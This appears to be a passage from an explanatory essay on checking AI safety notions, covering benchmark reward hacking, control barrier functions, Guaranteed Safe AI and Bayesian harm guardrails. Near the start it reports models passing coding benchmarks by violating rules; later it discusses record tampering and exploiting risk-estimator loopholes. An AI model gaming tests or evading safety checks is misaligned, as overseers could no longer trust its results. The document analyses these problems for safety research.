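Systems exploit written definitions too. Road Runner's score is an explicit formula, and the agent raised it by dying. Coding benchmarks are a more recent example, since a solution usually counts as correct if it passes a written set of tests. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examines "unearned passes" on one such benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

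| Model | Passes examined | Passes that involved a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The percentages aren't exactly comparable because the sets of tasks differ. But the high rates show that being able to read a rule doesn't stop systems from exploiting it. The lower rates for the newer models suggest that greater capability doesn't necessarily make this worse. CARE's results are consistent with these findings, since its mostly written rules prevented slightly less harm than auto mode in both of Wu and colleagues' tests.

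Written rules have an advantage when they cover a short list of things that a program can recognise exactly. The fixed gate worked because it only had to block particular requests, and an agent could get around it only by doing harm in a way the list didn't cover. Relative reachability, when calculated exactly in a small world, also has no estimation errors for a robot to exploit. The robot can still find a plan that the formula allows and Alice hates, though.

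This advantage shrinks in larger worlds. Krakovna and colleagues needed a neural network to approximate their penalty in their hardest gridworld, and Turner and colleagues used learned estimates in SafeLife. A system that optimises against such an estimate can exploit its errors, even if the formula behind it is clear. Auto mode similarly combines written rules with a learned classifier. Anthropic has added prohibitions that apply even if the user asks for the action, including one on sending secrets outside the organisation, but the classifier still has to recognise when an action would do that.

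## What can be checked once the notion is learned

An engineer could correctly prove that the robot that mistakenly learned to avoid rugs instead of vases will never step on a rug. The robot would still break a vase that stood in its way on a bare floor.

A proof can sometimes settle whether the robot obeys the notion it has learned, but not whether that notion is what Alice wanted, because a proof takes the notion as given, whether people wrote it or the robot learned it. Evidence that a notion is right has to come from people, who can read it, judge what the robot does, or give new demonstrations.

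### Reading the notion

Alice can read the weights on named features, which is how RLSP's unwarranted positive weight on carpets showed up. In the apple-picking world, Shah and colleagues found another spurious weight, a small reward for carrying an apple. It did no harm because the robot still put the apples in the basket, but someone reading the weights could have removed it before the robot started.

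Reading the weights can also reveal that something is unprotected. Anyone who had looked at RLSP's near-zero weight in the room with the far-away vase would have known that the vase was at risk. A missing feature is much harder to notice, because if the list has no entry for house plants, Alice has to think of them herself.

A neural network has no such list. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees, and they consider it a serious problem that people typically can't interpret learned reward models.

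People can sometimes look at a map of the network's output instead. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, trained a network to mark the positions that a simple robot should avoid, using demonstrations that steered around a circular obstacle. A map of the output shows that the network marked the obstacle. It also marked areas far from the obstacle, because the experts never went there. With 100 points along each axis, a map of a flat room takes 10,000 evaluations. Another of their tasks used a simulated drone with six state variables, so a map at the same resolution would take a trillion evaluations, and nobody could take in the result.

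Interpretability research studies a network's internal activity to work out what it computes. For safety notions, the clearest recent results show what a network lacks. In the maze tests by Mootz and colleagues, for example, the block was missing from the world model's features. Showing that a network has a safety notion and uses it is harder, because a network can register a hazard without avoiding it, as the robot models in *Beyond Behaviour* did.

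A more ambitious aim is to convert what a network has learned into program code that engineers can verify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this as a research direction. To illustrate its limits, the paper notes that a physicist could typically program a rocket-steering algorithm they had discovered, but not the algorithm they use to recognise their mother. A rule about how close a robot may come to a vase could probably be programmed too, but recognising which damage Alice would mind may be more like recognising a face. The code would then leave out that judgement, the part that most needs checking.

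### How much clean trials show

If a robot fails on each job with probability p, the chance that it completes n independent jobs without a failure is:

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean trials, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, 3,000 clean trials support a rate below 0.1%, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound to about 0.16%.

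Breaking something in 0.1% of jobs may still be too often. At that rate, a robot that does ten jobs a day will break something about every 100 days, and a million such robots will break about 10,000 things a day.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it can seem. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without needing its test driver probably fails less than once per million miles. This is right, but only with about 63% confidence, since a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. For 95% confidence, the car would have to drive about three million miles without a failure.

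The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If a tester runs 100 jobs in each of 30 homes, and failures depend mostly on the home, the evidence is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000. That evidence shows only that the robot is unsafe in fewer than about 10% of homes.

The conclusions we can draw from the trials also depend on who decides whether a run has failed. If a program scores each run against the learned notion, a record with no failures is evidence only that the robot follows that notion. If Alice inspects the room after each job, the record is also evidence that the notion is right. But if she notices only half of the damage, the upper bound doubles to 6/n.

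All of this applies only to situations like those in the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would make earlier test miles less informative. They also note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. Random trials provide little evidence about what happens when a system or a user searches for a gap, as the earlier results on miss rates under search showed.

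### Proving that a robot keeps to a limit

Engineers have a standard tool for proving that a machine stays within a limit, called a control barrier function. It gives each state x a number h(x), which is zero or more inside the permitted region and negative outside it. At every permitted state, the machine must have some available action that satisfies:

rate of change of h ≥ −α · h(x)

The machine's maximum approach speed falls as it nears the edge of the region. Suppose a robot must stay at least half a metre from a vase and can change its speed instantly. Let h be its distance from the vase minus 0.5, in metres, and let α be 1 per second. Its maximum approach speed, αh, is then 2 metres per second when it is 2.5 metres away and 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away. At half a metre the maximum is zero, so the robot can never come closer.

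A safety filter uses this inequality to check each action the robot plans. If the action satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest action that does. The hard part is finding a function h for which such an action always exists. For a heavy cart that takes 2 metres to stop, h has to depend on speed as well as distance.

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn the function from safe behaviour. They draw a small ball around each state the expert visited and treat these balls together as the demonstrated region. They then sample points from a thin layer around the region and treat them as unsafe, though no expert has said that they are. The learned function has to meet three conditions, each with some margin to spare:

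1. It is positive at the expert's states, except those too close to the edge.
2. It is negative at the sampled points in the surrounding layer.
3. The expert's own action satisfies the barrier inequality at each state the expert visited.

These conditions cover only a finite number of points, but a proof must also cover the points between them. Robey and colleagues do this by limiting how quickly the function can change. In their two-dimensional example, the function is at most −0.3 at every sampled point in the layer, and every point in the layer is within about 0.033 of a sampled point. If the function changes by less than 9 per unit of distance, it stays below zero throughout the layer. They found that this and the other conditions held for that example.

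The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of state variables. With 60 points along each axis, two variables require 3,600 points and six require about 47 billion. Demonstrations help because they concentrate on the part of the space that matters. The proof also needs a limit on how fast the function's slope can change, which is a problem for neural networks. Sampling was the only general method Robey and colleagues knew of for estimating this limit, and it can miss the worst case.

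The proof also assumes that the whole demonstrated region is safe. If Alice brushed past a vase in one demonstration and could easily have knocked it over, the calculation could still succeed, and it would then certify brushing past vases as safe for the robot.

A certificate can also cover far too little. In the two-dimensional example, every point with both coordinates at or below 1 was safe, but the learned safe set was only a ring between radii of about 0.23 and 0.40. The hole in the middle of the ring was also safe, but the method had treated points there as unsafe because they lay next to the demonstrated region. Robey and colleagues' partial remedy is to stop treating an area as unsafe if a robot could leave it only through the certified region.

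Their method requires an exact model of how actions change the state. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, allow errors in that model and in the robot's perception, as long as designers can bound both. They tested the method in a driving simulator with ordinary camera images. Bounding perception error is a strong requirement, though, because designers have to know the vision system's largest possible error.

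### Checking a finished certificate

Another approach is to train a neural barrier function without guarantees and verify it afterwards. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues do this in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025). They divide the state space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. Within each one, they calculate simple upper and lower bounds on the network's output and on how fast it changes. If the bounds show that the barrier conditions hold throughout the triangle, that triangle passes. If they show a violation, the whole function fails. If the bounds are too loose to show either, the program cuts the triangle in two and tries again.

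The program certified all six networks in the tests. The quickest took under 2 seconds, and the slowest, which had more than 3 million regions to examine, took about 36 minutes. An older solver took about 11 and 30 minutes on two networks that the program certified in 2 and 6 seconds, and it ran out of time on two others. The tests ran on a modest computer with a 6 GB graphics card.

Some systems have a structure that makes verification much easier. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, by Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), studies monotone systems, in which starting with more of something never leads to less of it later. For example, adding cars to a road network now can't reduce traffic an hour from now. They also require that if a state is unsafe, every higher state is unsafe too. A temperature limit meets this requirement, since if 72°C is too hot for a pan of wax,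 so is 80°C. With both properties, the verifier only has to check certain boundary points, and the number of simulator queries can grow in proportion to the number of state variables. They certified an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables and a traffic model with 1,000, where competing methods failed to converge or ran out of memory.

These are large advances in proving that a robot obeys a limit, but in both cases people specify the region to avoid. If that region were learned instead, the verifier would show that the robot obeys the learned limit, even where that limit is wrong.

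Yang and Sibai's experiments give some idea of how much those mistakes matter. They learned a constraint from demonstrations, used it to label states as safe or unsafe, and trained a neural barrier function on those labels. They tested this function but did not formally verify it. For comparison, they trained a second barrier function on the same data with the true labels.

| Task | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Goals reached, learned labels | Goals reached, true labels |
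|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot and round obstacle | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car and square obstacle | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Drone near the ground | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

With the true labels, any remaining collisions come from failures to learn or enforce the limit. The extra collisions in the other column come from a wrong notion of what to avoid, and they make up most of the drone's collisions. Part of that error came from a shortcut that saved training time. Without the shortcut, the drone's collision rate fell to 9.3%, still about six times the rate with true labels.

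The results were also very sensitive to the threshold at which a state counts as unsafe, and this threshold differed between tasks. Yang and Sibai suggest trying several thresholds and keeping the one that works best on validation data. But to count collisions in that data, someone must already know what a collision is. If nobody can state the limit, people would have to judge the runs themselves.

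### Learned specifications in Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues extend this kind of proof to AI systems in general. In their proposal, a world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

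A scale from 0 to 7 ranks specifications by how much safety each would provide if someone managed to build it, so a higher level isn't necessarily a better choice to pursue. The examples below are invented.

| Level | Kind of specification | Example for Alice's room |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | "Don't damage Alice's belongings" |
| 3 | Hand-written rules for a few easily formalised properties | Stay half a metre from these coordinates |
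| 4 | Formal logic that uses neural networks for some concepts | Never enter a state that this network classifies as "vase broken" |
| 5 | Parts written by AI and all audited by people | A checked definition of damage for each kind of object |
| 6 | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A complete formal definition of damage |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | A definition that also covers when Alice would want the vase broken |

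A learned limit with a verified certificate belongs at about level 4. Anyone can read the rule "never break a vase", and a verifier can check that the robot follows it, but nobody can read the network that determines what counts as a broken vase. The top of the scale is perfect value learning, which most supporters of a narrow notion consider unattainable.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that much work remains before reward learning can be a reliable source of specifications, citing the problems of identifiability and misspecification described earlier. But they suggest ways to limit what the system has to learn. For example, engineers can formally require a car not to hit anything even though they can't formally define what makes an image show a pedestrian. The system then has to learn only perception, because the requirement is already written down.

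They also suggest that AI systems could help people check whether a notion is right by finding cases where two candidate specifications disagree. A program that compared "avoid rugs" with "avoid vases" would produce the case of a vase on a bare floor, and Alice could settle the matter with one answer. However, the method can only compare candidates that have already been proposed.

A proof can be easier to trust than the system it is about, because people only have to understand the program that checks the proof, which can be a few hundred lines long. The world model is more likely to be the weak point. If it has a 0.01% chance of being wrong at each step, the chance that it is right for 1,000 steps in a row is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Even a perfect proof would then support only about 90% confidence that nothing has gone wrong.

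Critics can object that the world is too complex for such models. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This second reply shows that such a model could exist, but not that people could inspect it or would have it in time.

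Later work has not removed this obstacle. *The Singapore Consensus* lists guaranteed safety among its research priorities but describes world models with formal guarantees as still challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act and also build a simpler symbolic version of it for verification. It cites learned world models whose simplification error researchers can measure, but the combined system is only a proposal.

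### Bounding the probability of harm

A robot that is unsure what Alice minds could keep several theories and act on the most worrying plausible one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows when this gives a guarantee. In the paper, a theory predicts what the robot will observe and how likely each action is to cause harm. The robot updates the probability of each theory as data arrive, and a guardrail rejects any action whose estimated probability of harm is too high.

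In an invented example, Alice's robot wonders whether to throw away a cracked vase:

| Theory | Current probability | Chance that throwing it away is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Alice considers it rubbish | 70% | 1% |
| Alice hasn't decided | 25% | 10% |
| It is an heirloom awaiting repair | 5% | 95% |

The average chance of harm is about 8%, so a guardrail that limits the average to 20% lets the robot throw the vase away. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest chance of harm under any theory that is still plausible. They rank the theories by probability and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. With α at 0.1, the heirloom theory is excluded and the estimate is 10%. Lowering α to 0.01 keeps the theory and raises the estimate to 95%, so the guardrail stops the robot.

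They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds this estimate, as long as:

α < δ × (the probability that the true theory had at the start)

If the true theory had a prior probability of 10% and the designers want 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.005. The proof works even when the observations depend on one another, as they do when a robot's actions affect what it sees. If the observations are independent, a simpler rule also works eventually, but the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

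The true theory must be among the candidates and start with a probability above zero. The robot also has to calculate the probabilities accurately, which is intractable without approximation for realistic sets of theories. Designers don't have to write a definition of harm, but they do need a source of data about it, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

One test of the guardrails used an agent that repeatedly chooses among ten options with uncertain rewards. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. Because there were 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start, α would have to be below about 0.00005 for 95% confidence. But with α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected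 anything and usually underestimated the danger of harmful actions. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average.

Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, the agent still died often when the limit was too lax, allowing up to a 10% chance of harm per action. At exactly 10% per action, the chance of an explosion over 25 actions is 93%.

Unlike a barrier certificate, this approach deals directly with the possibility that the notion is wrong. Bengio and colleagues analyse a case like that of the robot that learns to avoid only the damage Alice would notice. One theory defines harm as damage, and another defines it as recorded damage. As long as the records are accurate, no data can separate the two. But a small enough α is likely to keep both theories in the set, so the robot can avoid tampering with the records, provided the correct theory counts tampering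 as harmful. The guarantee still depends on a set of theories that contains the right one, and people have to supply that set or the system that generates it.

Bengio and colleagues list this dependence among their open problems, along with the guardrail's excessive caution and the errors of learned estimates. They ask, for example, how to keep an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator. Nayebi's bounds on corrigibility have a similar weakness, because they depend on a worst-case error that developers can't measure.

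### Written policies that a model interprets

A policy such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec combines a written text with a learned interpretation. Suppose a household robot's policy is "don't throw away anything valuable". Alice may read this and approve, thinking it protects her grandmother's cracked vase, while the model applies "valuable" only to things someone would pay for.

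Dalrymple and colleagues put such policies at level 2, below hand-written rules for narrow properties. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

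The text still makes testing easier. When a model allows something it shouldn't, a person can compare its decision with the relevant sentence and see whether the text or the model's interpretation was wrong. For example, most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about the user's consent, so rewriting the list of dangers wouldn't have helped. A learned penalty provides no text for this comparison.

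The tests have to cover each part of the policy. If a policy has 20 clauses and developers want to show that the model misapplies each one less than 0.1% of the time, they need about 3,000 trials per clause without an error, or 60,000 in all. If they then retrain the model, they have to repeat the tests even if the text hasn't changed, because the model's interpretation of it may have changed.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to apply their bounds to such policies. A system would translate each sentence into several possible formal meanings and give each a probability. In the vase example, one meaning of "valuable" would cover only resale value and another would include sentimental value. A cautious guardrail would protect the vase as long as the second meaning remained plausible. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to build such a translator, and people would still have to check the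 interpretations it had learned.

The scores below are rough judgements of how well each approach can be checked in its current form. The last column covers only whether a system obeys the notion, since no approach offers a proof that the notion is right.

| Approach | Reading | Testing | Proving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definable proxies, such as relative reachability | High: the formula is short and explicit | High in small worlds: anyone can change a part and rerun the test | Medium: possible in small worlds, but large ones need learned estimates |
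| RLSP with named features | High for the weights, low for missing features | Medium: people must judge the results outside toy worlds | Medium: possible in a small world with known rules |
| Permissions learned by asking | High: each feature is locked or free | High for the listed features | High if the model of the robot's actions is correct |
| Neural limits learned from demonstrations | Low, except for maps of two or three variables | Medium: people must judge the results | Medium: verifiers need known or specially structured dynamics |
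| Trained corrigibility | Low | Medium: shutdown tests are easy to score, but a model may recognise them | Low: existing bounds need a worst-case error that nobody can measure |
| Bayesian harm bounds | Medium: depends on whether people can read the theories | Medium: only toy tests so far | Medium: the bound holds if the true theory is a candidate |
| Written policies that a model interprets | High for the text, low for the interpretation | Medium: the text helps people judge each decision | Low |
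| Full value learning | Low | Low: people would have to judge every kind of outcome | Low |
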